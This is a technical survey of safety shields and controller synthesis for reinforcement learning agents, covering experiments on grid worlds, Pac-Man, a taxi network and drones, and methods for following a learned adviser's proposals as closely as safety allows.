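Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks. In two of them, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a given order. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for each safety violation. The learner used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every action in every state.

On the first grid, which was nine by nine cells, the robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The researchers compared a plain learner, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a shielded learner that submitted three ranked actions to a post-shield and was penalized for any the shield corrected. The plain and shielded learners reached the maximum reward, but the unshielded learner with large penalties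 did not. The shielded learner was also faster and never violated the specification.

The second grid had 15 by 9 cells and an opponent circling the centre. Its shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. Only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected proposals found the best path, and the others settled on worse ones. In principle, such penalties don't lower the best achievable reward, because the learner can always propose a safe action directly, but this result shows that they can affect what a learner finds in limited time.

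In the third task, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. A deep neural network chose among eight headings. The shield took 2 seconds to compute, and its only information about the car's position was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car, trained without punishment for overridden proposals, never crashed and learned faster.

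The benefits were smaller in the other two tasks. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of the surfacing rules but did not change the learner's score. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners all found an optimal policy for saving energy, but the shielded ones found it much faster.

The grid shields used exact models of their environments, and all the specifications were simple. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks where the abstraction is coarse and the shield blocks many useful actions.

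### Shielding during training or only afterwards

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares shields on systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. The models are a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion, a random walk, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. In this paper, a "pre-shield" is active during training and a "post-shield" is added only afterward, whereas the post-shields of Alshiekh and colleagues were already active during training. The 2023 comparison therefore measures the effect of training with a shield, and cannot show whether it is better to place the shield before or after the adviser.

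The researchers trained each type of agent ten times and evaluated it on 1,000 runs each time. They also varied the training penalty for safety violations from 0 to 1,000. Agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty was small, but they violated the safety requirement. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. Among the shielded agents, those that trained with the shield performed better. The researchers built the shields from simulated samples, so the evidence for their safety is statistical. In the evaluation, they found no unsafe runs with the shields they used.

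For the car-following task, they also tested whether a better choice of replacement could make up for training without a shield. Lower costs are better, and interventions are steps at which the shield overrides the agent:

| Shield and replacement rule | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training, chosen for fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
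| Added after training, chosen for lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Compared with random replacements, training with the shield lowered the cost by 39 per cent, while the best replacement rule lowered it by only 5 per cent. An agent trained without the shield learns to reach situations that are valuable only if it can then take unsafe actions. Once the shield blocks those actions, even a good replacement starts from a poor situation. Choosing replacements by the agent's own preferences did slightly worse than choosing at random, so a ranking doesn't always help as much as in the bridge example. Estimates that the agent learned without the shield can be misleading when the shield intervenes repeatedly.

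The table also shows that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean better performance. The rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost, and the rule with the lowest cost among the replacement rules had the most interventions. A designer who adds a shield to a finished policy has to decide whether fewer interventions or lower cost matters more.

Könighofer and colleagues report similar benefits from shielded training in their 2025 overview. In one demonstration, a simulated drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. A pre-shield treated the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. Averaged over five training runs, the agents with and without the shield eventually reached similar rewards. The unshielded agent had many collisions along the way, while the shielded agent had none and converged in a fraction of the time because it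 didn't have to learn how to avoid the other drone.

According to the overview, shields can also slow learning. A restrictive shield may keep the learner away from states it must explore to find the best policy, and experience of unsafe states can help it generalise. Post-shields can also interfere with exploration by overriding the learner's actions.

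## Optimising a quantity under a hard safety requirement

Under the conditions in the previous section, a learner that trains behind a shield converges to the best policy that uses only safe actions. If the designer can write down the reward and knows the plant's transition probabilities, an algorithm can compute that policy directly, without an adviser. The algorithm also gives the highest expected reward that any surely safe controller can reach in the model, so the designer can measure how far an advised controller falls short of it.

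### Why deleting unsafe actions is enough

Suppose the plant is an MDP with finitely many states, where each state shows whether a violation has occurred. If the requirement depends on history, the state includes the safety automaton's state, as before. Let W be the winning region when the plant's random outcomes are treated as the opponent's moves. An action a is safe in a state s of W if every state s′ with p(s′ | s, a) > 0 lies in W.

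A policy that starts in W meets the requirement on every possible run exactly when it never chooses an unsafe action. As in the safety game, safe actions keep every run inside W.

Conversely, suppose the policy chooses an unsafe action with positive probability after some possible history. It can then reach a state outside W, from which an opponent could force a violation in finitely many moves. The plant makes each of those moves with positive probability, so some possible run of the policy violates the requirement.

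Deleting the unsafe actions leaves a smaller MDP whose policies are exactly the surely safe policies of the original. The deletion removes whole actions, so the outcome probabilities of the remaining actions don't change. Each of these policies therefore has the same runs and expected reward in both models, so the best policy of the smaller MDP is the best surely safe policy of the original. This holds for both discounted reward and mean payoff, because the argument doesn't depend on how the rewards are combined.

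For the discounted reward, value iteration finds the best policy. It starts with V(s) = 0 for every state in W and repeats the update

V(s) ← r(s) + γ · max over safe a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. The controller then takes a safe action that attains the maximum.

Removing unsafe actions before optimising can give a better policy than optimising first and adding a shield afterwards. Suppose a robot can safely go left or right. On the left it can earn 10 with an unsafe action or 1 with a safe one, and on the right it can earn 6 safely. An adviser trained without the safety requirement values left at 10 and right at 6, so it proposes left. A shield allows this move but then blocks the unsafe action, and the robot earns only 1, whatever rule the shield uses to replace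 blocked actions. If the unsafe action is removed before optimising, the value of left falls to 1, so the best policy goes right and earns 6. The car-following experiment by Brorholt and colleagues showed the same pattern.

### What the computation needs

Computing W requires only a list of possible outcomes. Computing the best safe policy also requires their probabilities and a reward for every state, and a designer often has neither. Even when both are available, the model may be too large to solve.

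Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, estimate that exact tools for analysing MDPs, such as Storm, can handle up to about 10⁸ states. One of their test cases is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player has to eat all the food pills in a maze without touching a ghost. A maze of 9 by 21 cells already has about 10¹⁶ states, because the state records which pills are left. But the pills don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, and without them only about 10⁷ states remain. An exact tool can therefore solve the safety problem but not the problem of scoring the most points. Advice is useful in such cases because the adviser can handle the optimisation without a proof, and the shield only has to solve the safety problem.

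The computed optimum is an upper bound on an advised controller's score only if the adviser has no information beyond what is in the model. For example, if the ghosts turn at random in the model but the adviser can see which way a ghost is about to turn, the advised controller could score higher than the model's best policy.

### Best on average, in the worst case, or both

So far, "best" has meant the highest expected reward. A designer may instead want the highest guaranteed reward, or the highest expected reward among policies that guarantee some minimum. A small example shows how the three differ.

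A delivery robot has to go up one floor, and every route is safe. The ramp always takes 4 minutes. The robot can also wait for the lift. At the end of each minute of waiting, the lift arrives with probability 1/2, and the ride takes 1 minute. After any minute without a lift, the robot can still switch to the ramp.

| Criterion | Policy | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | wait until the lift comes | 3 minutes | no limit |
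| Best in the worst case | take the ramp at once | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Best on average, never above 6 minutes | wait up to 2 minutes, then take the ramp | 3.25 minutes | 6 minutes |

If the robot waits for the lift however long it takes, the trip averages 3 minutes, two for the lift to arrive and one for the ride. Under the third policy, the robot needs 2 minutes with probability 1/2, 3 minutes with probability 1/4 and 6 minutes with probability 1/4, so the average is 3.25 minutes. The guarantee therefore adds 15 seconds to the average.

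Bruyère, Filiot, Randour and Raskin call the third criterion "beyond worst-case synthesis". The average of 3.25 minutes depends on the probabilities, but the guarantee holds whatever they are. If the lift is out of order, the first policy waits forever, while the third still arrives after 6 minutes.

In this example, the deletion method can also solve the combined problem. "Arrive within 6 minutes" is a safety specification, and the designer only has to add the elapsed time to the state. After two minutes of waiting, a third could lead to 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, so the algorithm deletes "wait" in that state and optimises the average over the remaining actions. A minimum for the mean payoff doesn't reduce to safety in this way. No finite part of a run determines its long-run average, so an observer can't tell at any point that the run has violated the minimum.

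### Soft requirements written as formulas

A designer may find it easier to write a soft objective as a logical formula than as a reward. *DCSynth* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2019) presents a tool that takes two formulas, one that must hold at every step and one that should hold at as many steps as possible. Both are written in Quantified Discrete Duration Calculus, a logic that can describe and count events over stretches of time. It can express, for example, "at least one reply in any three cycles of continuous requests". Whether a formula holds at a given step depends only on the run so far, so a finite automaton can track it. The logic can express deadlines but not general liveness requirements.

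The tool first computes the maximally permissive supervisor for the hard formula. This is the name in supervisory control theory for the most permissive strategy. It then adds the automaton for the soft formula and gives each step a weight w of 1 if the soft formula holds there and 0 otherwise. Starting from V₀(s) = 0, it computes

Vₙ₊₁(s) = average over inputs i of { max over allowed outputs o of [ w(s, i, o) + Vₙ(s′) ] },

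where s′ is the state after input i and output o. The maximum is inside the average because the controller sees each input before it chooses an output. V_H(s) is then the expected number of steps among the next H at which the soft formula holds, if the controller chooses well and all inputs are equally likely. The tool keeps the outputs that attain the maximum and breaks ties by an order of preference from the designer, such as "pump off" before "pump on".

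In one of the two case studies, a controller drains a mine. The pump must be off when methane is present or the water is not high, and the water must not stay high for more than eight cycles. No controller can meet both requirements if methane leaks last too long or the pump is too weak. The usual remedy is to require them only as long as certain assumptions hold, for example that leaks are short and rare. The second case study is an arbiter that shares a resource among five clients. It should serve every client within three cycles, assuming that at most two clients request access at the same time.

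Wakankar and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the specification, with H = 50. The last two columns give the long-run share of steps at which the commitment holds under random inputs:

| Hard requirement | Soft requirement | Mine pump | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| the commitment | none | no controller exists | no controller exists |
| the commitment while the assumptions hold | none | 0% | 0% |
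| none | the commitment | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| the commitment while the assumptions hold | the commitment | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The second row shows a weakness of purely hard specifications. Random inputs eventually break the assumptions, and from then on every output satisfies the conditional requirement, so synthesis may return a controller that ignores the commitment. If the commitment is a soft requirement instead, the controller still meets it almost all the time.

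In these two cases, the tool's optimised supervisor guaranteed the commitment on the same input sequences with or without the hard requirement. Wakankar and colleagues point out that this need not hold in general, so a designer who needs the guarantee still has to state the requirement. The specifications were also small, and value iteration took less than two seconds.

A further experiment varied H for the arbiter, again with five clients. A reply within three cycles was only a soft requirement, weighted more heavily for higher-numbered clients. With H = 1, only the client with the highest weight was guaranteed a reply within three cycles, and the other four could wait forever. With H = 2, two clients were guaranteed a reply within three cycles, and with H = 3 or more, three were. Three is the maximum because the arbiter can serve only one client per cycle. *DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and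 Matteplackel, 2017) describes an earlier version of the tool, which always chose the output that satisfied the most important soft requirements at the current step, with no guarantee for the run as a whole.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

With a pure safety requirement, a best policy always exists. There may not be one if something must also keep happening. Suppose a taxi earns 1 per step in town, loses 1 per step at the petrol station, and must keep returning to the station forever. Making its next visit one step later always increases its discounted reward. The taxi can get as close as it likes to the reward for never visiting, but no permitted plan attains it.

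*Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets a reward threshold for a game of this kind. The controller must satisfy a temporal formula and achieve a discounted reward of at least v on every run, whatever the environment does. This worst-case criterion involves no probabilities.

An automaton can check the threshold while the run is in progress. Bansal and colleagues divide the reward at step t by dᵗ, so their d is 1/γ. Suppose v = 0 and every reward w is a whole number between −μ and μ. The automaton keeps a balance b that starts at 0 and changes at each step to d·b + w. The balance is the discounted reward so far, measured in the value of the current step. On the same scale, all future rewards together can add or subtract at most

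μ/d + μ/d² + μ/d³ + … = μ/(d − 1).

The run is certain to meet the threshold once the balance reaches this limit, and certain to miss it once the balance falls below the negative of the limit. The automaton has to store the exact balance while it is between the two limits.

If d is a whole number, so is the balance, and there are only finitely many values between the limits. But even the smallest usable whole number, d = 2, means γ = 0.5, which gives rewards a few steps ahead very little weight. In one example, this leads a robot in a shop to collect nearby rewards and let a person trap it in an aisle. Giving later rewards more weight requires a d closer to 1, and the balance can then take infinitely many values. The 2022 method rounds the balance down to a multiple of a small fraction at every step, which leaves finitely many.

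For d = 1.5 and μ = 1, the limit is 2. With rounding to quarters, the automaton accepts a run once its balance reaches 2.5, to allow for rounding error. Suppose the rewards are −1, 0 and then 1 forever. The balance goes through −1, −1.5, −1.25, −1, −0.5, 0.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so the automaton accepts after eight steps. The exact discounted reward is 1/3. If the second reward is −1 instead of 0, the exact discounted reward is −1/3, and the automaton rejects the run when the balance falls to −2.5.

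Because the automaton only rounds down, it never accepts a run that misses the threshold. It may reject a run that exceeds the threshold slightly, in this example by less than 0.75. The algorithm can therefore fail to find a controller that exists, but any controller it returns is correct. Finer rounding reduces the gap but makes the automaton larger. The automaton also grows as d approaches 1, by a factor of about four each time d − 1 halves.

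The algorithm combines this automaton with the plant and the automaton for the temporal formula, then solves the resulting game. If the formula only requires avoiding some states and reaching others, this takes time proportional to the size of the game. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on a robot that collects groceries while keeping its distance from a person, and on a robot that shares a conveyor belt with a person. The games had up to 60,540 states before the threshold automaton was added. The program solved almost all of the cases within the limit of 750 seconds each.

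### Tree search pruned by a formula

When a model is too large to solve in advance, a controller can plan only from the current state. Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of possible futures up to H steps ahead. In each round it follows the tree down from the current state, choosing at each node the action with the highest value of

(average reward so far) + C·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new node, it plays random continuations to estimate the node's value, and then updates the averages along the path. The controller executes the action that looks best and starts a new search from the next state.

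In *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020) add logical formulas, which they call "advice", to this search to guide the optimiser. With a shield, the advice instead comes from an optimiser without guarantees and goes to a controller that enforces a formula.

The search can use a selection formula, which removes actions from the tree, and a simulation formula, which discards random continuations that violate it. For Pac-Man, both formulas require that he touch no ghost. The selection formula keeps an action only if Pac-Man can then avoid contact for the next few steps, whatever the ghosts do. A solver for logical formulas checks this at each node as the search reaches it, which avoids computing the winning region for the whole maze.

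In unpruned tree search, the expected error of the value at the root after n rounds is of the order of (ln n)/n, and the probability of recommending an action that is not optimal for the next H steps tends to zero. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that this still holds with both formulas, provided that the selection formula never removes the actions of an optimal policy. A large enough penalty for losing is one way to ensure this. Even without this condition, their proof shows that the search converges to the best policy in the pruned tree. For a hard requirement, the designer wants this policy even if an unsafe one would score higher.

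In the experiments, Pac-Man's controller planned 10 steps ahead with 100 rounds of search per move. Pac-Man won by eating all 25 pills and lost by touching a ghost, and the game was a draw if neither happened within 300 steps. A chasing ghost took the direction that brought it closest to Pac-Man 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the number of wins in 100 games.

| Method | Small maze, 4 random ghosts | Small maze, 1 chasing and 3 random ghosts | Large maze, 4 random ghosts |
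|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| With selection formula | 25 | 16 | not reported |
| With simulation formula | 71 | 27 | not reported |
| With both | 85 | 33 | 95 |
| Human players | 44 | 24 | not reported |

Most of the improvement came from the simulation formula, which offers no protection against ghosts by itself. It probably helped because a Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost, so ordinary random continuations are a poor guide to how good a position is. Extra computing time doesn't explain the difference. The search with both formulas took about three times as long per move as the plain search, but tripling the plain search's budget only raised its wins from 17 to 26.

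These results come without a safety guarantee. Even with both formulas, Pac-Man lost 15 of 100 games in the small maze with random ghosts. The selection formula covered only the next three steps, so he could walk into a position where ghosts would trap him on the fourth. When no action was safe for three steps, the search dropped the formula. Several ghosts can also corner Pac-Man whatever he does, so a surely safe policy may not exist. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that a shield computed in advance could replace the selection formula. The search would then have the shield's guarantee and still converge, but computing the shield requires solving the safety game for the whole maze.

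### Training a faster policy from the search

Plain tree search took an average of 200 seconds per Pac-Man move in the 2020 experiments. A version with both formulas but fewer rounds and samples won 76 per cent of its games and took 5 seconds per move on a laptop, which is still slow for real-time control. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate the slow computations, so that the controller only has to evaluate a network.

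They tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot has to cross slippery ice to a target while avoiding holes. The game is small enough for Storm to compute the best policy, which reached the target in 93 per cent of games on 1,000 random layouts. A network trained on this policy's decisions reached it in 81 per cent. Tree search reached it in 77 per cent, and a network trained on tree search in 69 per cent. Both networks did worse than the methods they imitated, but the one trained on the best policy still did better than tree search.

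For Pac-Man, the researchers trained a network to estimate, for each action, the highest probability of avoiding ghosts over the next eight steps. Training on random positions works badly here because positions where a mistake is fatal seldom come up. The researchers instead let the current network play, compared its estimates with exact ones from Storm, and added every position with an error above 0.2 to the training data. After five rounds, Pac-Man survived 300 steps in 58 per cent of games when following the network, compared with 70 per cent using the exact probabilities and 18 per cent using a network trained on the same number of random positions. Generating the data and training took 9,000 hours of processor time.

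A network can also agree with the exact policy in almost every state and still fail badly if one of its few errors leads into a hole. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore measure a network's success rate in simulated games as well as its accuracy. By the bound they use, 738 games are enough to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Such an estimate doesn't show that every run is safe, so under a hard requirement the trained network can only be an adviser behind a shield.

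## Following advice as closely as safety allows

A controller advised by a trained network should meet the hard requirement and otherwise follow the network's advice as closely as possible. "Closely" can reasonably be defined in several ways, which can lead to different actions in the same situation.

### Three measures of closeness

Following advice as closely as safety allows can mean executing every safe proposal and replacing every unsafe one, as a minimally interfering shield does. Bloem and colleagues prove that a shield that is optimal by their measure does not deviate from a design's output before a violation is unavoidable. The rule of replacing only unsafe proposals does not specify the replacement, and in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) a post-shield returns a set of actions that the plant may execute instead.

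Closeness can also mean agreement, the number of steps in a run at which the controller executes the proposed action. For a run of fixed length, maximising agreement is the same as minimising the simple interference score in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), which assigns 1 to every changed action and 0 to every unchanged one.

If actions are numbers, such as speeds or steering angles, the designer can also measure the distance between the proposed and the executed action. A 1-degree correction then counts less than a 40-degree correction.

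Suppose a drone flies five steps through a town. The adviser first proposes flying straight ahead into a narrow street, and this step is safe. In that street, each of the adviser's next four proposals would make the drone hit a wall, so the controller has to correct each one by 5 degrees. The controller could instead start by turning 40 degrees into a wide street, where the next four proposals are safe.

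| | Enter the narrow street | Turn into the wide street |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in five steps | 1 | 4 |
| Safe proposals declined | 0 | 1 |
| Total correction | 20 degrees | 40 degrees |

A controller that overrides the advice only when forced enters the narrow street, as does one that minimises the total correction. A controller that maximises agreement with the advice turns and takes the wide street. When a controller minimises the size of its corrections, its choice also depends on how they are added up. If each correction in the narrow street were 15 degrees, the total there would be 60 degrees, and a controller that minimises the total would take the wide street. A controller that minimises the sum of squared corrections would still fly straight on into the narrow street, because that sum would be 900 there and 1,600 in the wide street.

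None of these measures tracks performance directly. Agreement counts every step equally, even if one step decides whether a taxi reaches a passenger and another makes no difference. The advice can also be bad. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues searched a model of their taxi network for unusual runs and found one in which the taxi circles without ever collecting anyone, as would a controller that fully agreed with that model.

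### Why agreement needs a model of the adviser

A controller that overrides the adviser only when safety requires it needs to know just the current proposal, but maximising agreement over a whole run also requires predicting later proposals. If the controller knows nothing about the adviser, any guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of proposals, which amounts to treating the adviser as an opponent.

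With the worst possible adviser, a safe controller may be unable to guarantee that it ever follows the advice. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor always has an unsafe action available, such as steering into a wall, and this adviser proposes it at every step.

Even where most proposals are safe, the guaranteed share of agreement can fall to zero in the long run. In the 100-litre water tank, for example, suppose the level is 50 litres, the valve is closed and free to change, and the adviser always proposes changing the setting. In the worst case, users draw no water and every opening adds 6 litres. The controller can agree to open the valve eight times, at 50, 56 and so on up to 92 litres, and to close it after each opening. The level is then 98 litres, and opening the valve is no longer safe. The adviser keeps proposing it and the level never falls, so the controller never agrees again.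 It has agreed a total of 16 times, and no other strategy guarantees more.

A model of the adviser rules out most such sequences. If the model specifies that the adviser opens the valve at 20 litres and closes it at 80, the controller can follow the advice at every step, because both changes are always safe.

### The agreement game

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues model the adviser as the decision tree, or forest of trees, that they fitted to the network's decisions. Each inner node of a tree tests a condition on the plant's state, such as whether a passenger is to the left of the taxi, and each leaf specifies an action.

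Reasoning about the network directly would be far harder. In one test, a logic solver had to find runs of six to nine steps in which the taxi does not collect the closest passenger first. With a forest of five trees, it took less than half a second per run on average. With the network, a search for a run of only two steps had not finished after 20 minutes.

The game uses two partitions of the plant's states. The designer supplies Γ₁, which must be fine enough to express the requirement. For the taxi, a class of Γ₁ could contain all states with the same taxi position and the same time since the last fuel stop. The tree determines Γ₂, in which two states share a class if they follow the same path from the root to a leaf. The tree therefore suggests a single action a(γ₂) for all states in a class γ₂. With a forest, states in the same class follow the same path in every tree.

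Each turn starts in a class γ₁ of the designer's partition. The opponent, who represents the plant, picks a class γ₂ that shares at least one state with γ₁. This choice reveals the suggestion a(γ₂). The controller then picks an action a and receives a reward of 1 if a = a(γ₂) and 0 otherwise. The game moves to the smallest class γ₁′ that contains every state the plant can reach from γ₁ ∩ γ₂ under a.

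For a run of fixed length, the score is the sum of these rewards. The value of the game is

x* = max over f of min over g of Score(f, g),

where f is a strategy for the controller and g one for the opponent. For a safety specification, an algorithm can compute the value backwards from the end of the run. Let Vₙ(γ₁) be the agreement that the controller can guarantee in the remaining n steps. It is −∞ for any class that violates the requirement. For all other classes, V₀(γ₁) = 0 and

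Vₙ(γ₁) = min over γ₂ of max over a of { [a = a(γ₂)] + Vₙ₋₁(γ₁′) },

where the square bracket is 1 if the controller accepts the suggestion and 0 if it does not. In the drone example, accepting the first proposal gives 1 + 0 = 1 and declining it gives 0 + 4 = 4, so the controller declines.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper assigns a score of plus infinity to a play that violates the requirement and states its theorem for x* < ∞. This must be a slip, because the controller maximises the score and would therefore do best by violating the requirement. A violation must score minus infinity, and the condition must be x* > −∞.

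The corrected theorem is that if x* > −∞, then on every run of the plant, the controller built from an optimal strategy f* satisfies the requirement and agrees with the tree on at least x* steps.

The proof matches each run with a play of the game that passes through the same classes and has the same number of agreements. Such a play always exists. At every step the plant's actual state lies in exactly one class γ₂, and the opponent can choose that class. The plant's next state then lies in γ₁′, because γ₁′ contains every state the plant can reach. No play against f* scores below x*, so no run violates the requirement or has fewer than x* agreements.

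The bound can be far too low, because the opponent can do things that the plant cannot. After each move, the opponent may choose any γ₂ that overlaps γ₁′, even if the plant could not have reached any state in the overlap. If the classes of Γ₁ record only the taxi's position and its fuel clock, the opponent can act as if the passengers had jumped to new places at every step, although real passengers stay put until the taxi collects them. The suggestions may then send the taxi left and right in turn.

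### The taxi experiment

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with three passengers. They trained a network with two hidden layers for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 100 for each passenger and a small extra one for getting closer to a passenger. They then fitted several tree models to its decisions in 1,000 further episodes. The synthesised controllers had to reach a petrol station at least every 30 steps, a rule that neither the network nor the tree models had to follow.

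| Source of advice | Average passengers in 1,000 steps, without the fuel rule | Controller synthesised from it, with the fuel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 159 | none |
| One tree of depth 10 | 147 | 122 |
| Five trees of depth 6 | 154 | 96 |
| 100 boosted trees of depth 10 | 158 | not reported |

Both controllers clearly improve on ordinary synthesis, which ignores passengers. It is harder to judge how much performance they lose unnecessarily, because the experiment includes no best safe policy for comparison. The fuel rule alone requires at least 33 stops in 1,000 steps. If each stop took as long as collecting one passenger, the network's average would fall from 159 to about 126. The tree's controller averages 122, so the fuel rule may account for most of the gap between it and the network.

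The forest imitated the network better than the single tree did, yet its controller collected 26 fewer passengers. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that both models learned from states that the network visits while it is free to collect passengers. A taxi that has to keep returning to the station also reaches other states, and the averages of 147 and 154 show little about how good the suggestions are there. The game also maximises guaranteed agreement, which a controller can increase without collecting more passengers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the paper reports no spread for the averages. The experiment does show that a model's score when it drives the taxi alone is a poor predictor of its value as an adviser.

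### Can a shield get past a new wall?

In a further test, the researchers added a wall that was absent during training. In the published snapshots, a controller built from a forest crosses the wall, while a shielded network gets stuck. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues conclude that crossing such a wall is "inherently impossible" for a shield. They argue that when the network proposes an unsafe action, a shield can at best pick an arbitrary substitute.

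That argument applies only to shields that choose their substitutes arbitrarily. Suppose the passenger is behind a wall and the network proposes driving into the wall from every cell along it. If the shield alternates between substituting "left" and "right", the taxi just moves back and forth. But the shield's plant model must include the wall, or the shield could not block the move. The shield can therefore compute a route around the wall and substitute "left" every time until the taxi reaches the end.

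Even with a good substitute action, the taxi can get stuck. After each sideways step, the network may propose stepping back. This is safe, so a shield that overrides only unsafe proposals has to execute it, and the taxi goes back and forth forever. To get past the wall, the shield would have to override some safe proposals too. It could decide which ones by running the network on simulated future states, without knowing how the network works internally. The obstacle is therefore the rule for overriding, and using a readable model is one way to replace it with a better rule.

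Maximising agreement doesn't fully explain the crossing either, since a controller could also agree often by driving away from the wall. According to the paper, its controller steered towards areas where the forest was "certain" of its action, and these were often near passengers. The evidence is two snapshots, with no count of how often either controller succeeded.

### Errors in the two models

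The agreement game relies on a model of the adviser and a model of the plant, and errors in them have different consequences.

The safety proof holds for any tree, however badly it imitates the network. The paths of any tree divide the states into classes, and the controller can find the current class by evaluating the tree in the plant's current state. Poor suggestions from the tree lower performance, but the strategy still rejects every suggestion that could lead to a safety violation.

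The agreement theorem counts agreements with the tree. On any run, the controller agrees with the network on at least x* − d steps, where d is the number of steps at which the tree and the network differ. The method sets no limit on d, but the solver test gives a rough idea of the differences. Between 77 and 90 per cent of the unusual runs it found for the forest were also runs of the network, depending on the passenger and the length of the run.

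An error in the plant model can cost safety, as the stronger pump did in the water tank example.

A tree can also become part of the plant model. In another example from the same paper, a bus has to travel between two stations on a grid it shares with a taxi. If the taxi is an opponent, it can park at a station and block the bus forever, so no controller exists. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead assume that the taxi follows a tree extracted from its network, which lets them synthesise a controller for the bus. But if a network drives the real taxi, a single difference between network and tree may cause a collision. For future work, they suggest a model that lists several actions in each state and provably always includes the network's choice. The bus would then be safe against every listed action.

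### The closest safe number

For numerical actions, a method can look for safe actions near the proposed one. During synthesis, *NNSynth* (2021) divides the state space into cells and, for each cell, tries only control values within a few small steps of the network's output at the cell's centre. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) searches for a simple program whose actions stay close to the network's. The program serves as a shield by marking out a set of safe states within which the network acts freely, so the program doesn't have to perform as well as the network.

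A shield can also find the closest safe number while the plant is running. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build such shields for temporal logic with arithmetic, in which a formula can contain statements such as y > 9. Their running example is

G( (x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x) ),

where x is a whole number that comes from the environment and y is the controller's output. If x is 5 at one step and 14 at the next, y has to be between 10 and 14 at that next step. The closest safe replacement is 14 for a proposal of 20 and 10 for a proposal of 3, while a proposal of 12 needs no replacement.

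A synthesis algorithm cannot list infinitely many numbers, so the method first turns the formula into one without arithmetic. It replaces "x < 10", "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" with true-or-false variables. It then adds a formula that specifies which combinations of truth values the controller can produce for each input. For example, if x is 9, no whole number y makes both "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" false, but if x is 8, y = 9 does. The inputs fall into three groups: up to 8, exactly 9, and 10 or more. The result is a finite game with an ordinary winning region.

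At each step, the shield works out which of the statements are true for the proposed number and checks whether the winning region allows that combination. If it doesn't, a solver looks for a number that produces an allowed combination. To get the closest one, the shield adds a soft constraint that no other allowed number may be nearer to the proposal. The solver satisfies soft constraints only after all the hard ones, so this cannot make the result unsafe. A closest safe value always exists for whole numbers, but may not for real numbers. For example, if y has to be above 9 and the proposal is 3, 9.01 is closer than 9.1, and there is always another safe value closer still.

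Faster versions of these shields override the adviser more often. The designer can leave out the group of inputs up to 8, because an input of 9 is harder to handle, giving the controller fewer options. The shield is still correct, but it may replace a safe proposal such as y = 2 at x = 0. The designer can also skip the winning region and synthesise a single controller that fixes one combination of true and false statements at each step. The adviser can still choose any numerical value that fits the combination. Without numbers, the shield would make every decision and the advice would have no effect.

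Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with an earlier method on 13 specifications. Their shields checked a proposal and chose an allowed combination in less than half the time the earlier method took for the check alone. Computing the final number took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. Asking for the closest safe number raised the shields' average only slightly, to about 0.171 milliseconds. The comparison doesn't cover how well a plant performs with these replacements.

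### Smaller corrections over several steps

The smallest correction now can lead to larger corrections later. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, measured by straight-line distance. They note that this gives no long-run guarantee and call the choice of the best replacement an open problem.

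*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) studies the oscillation that short-sighted corrections can cause. At every time step, the filter plans a safe path several steps ahead, ending in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. The standard version chooses the path whose first action is closest to the one the adviser proposes. If the adviser keeps steering a drone towards a boundary, the drone flies right up to it before the filter pushes it back. The drone oscillates because the adviser then steers it towards the boundary again.

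The new version minimises the corrections over the next M steps together:

Σ w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed from j = 0 to M − 1,

where π(xⱼ) is the adviser's proposal in the predicted state xⱼ, uⱼ is the planned action and w(j) is a weight. With M = 1 this is the standard filter. A larger M makes the filter intervene earlier, so it may change a proposal that is still safe. In experiments with a small real drone, M = 10 reduced the average width of the oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

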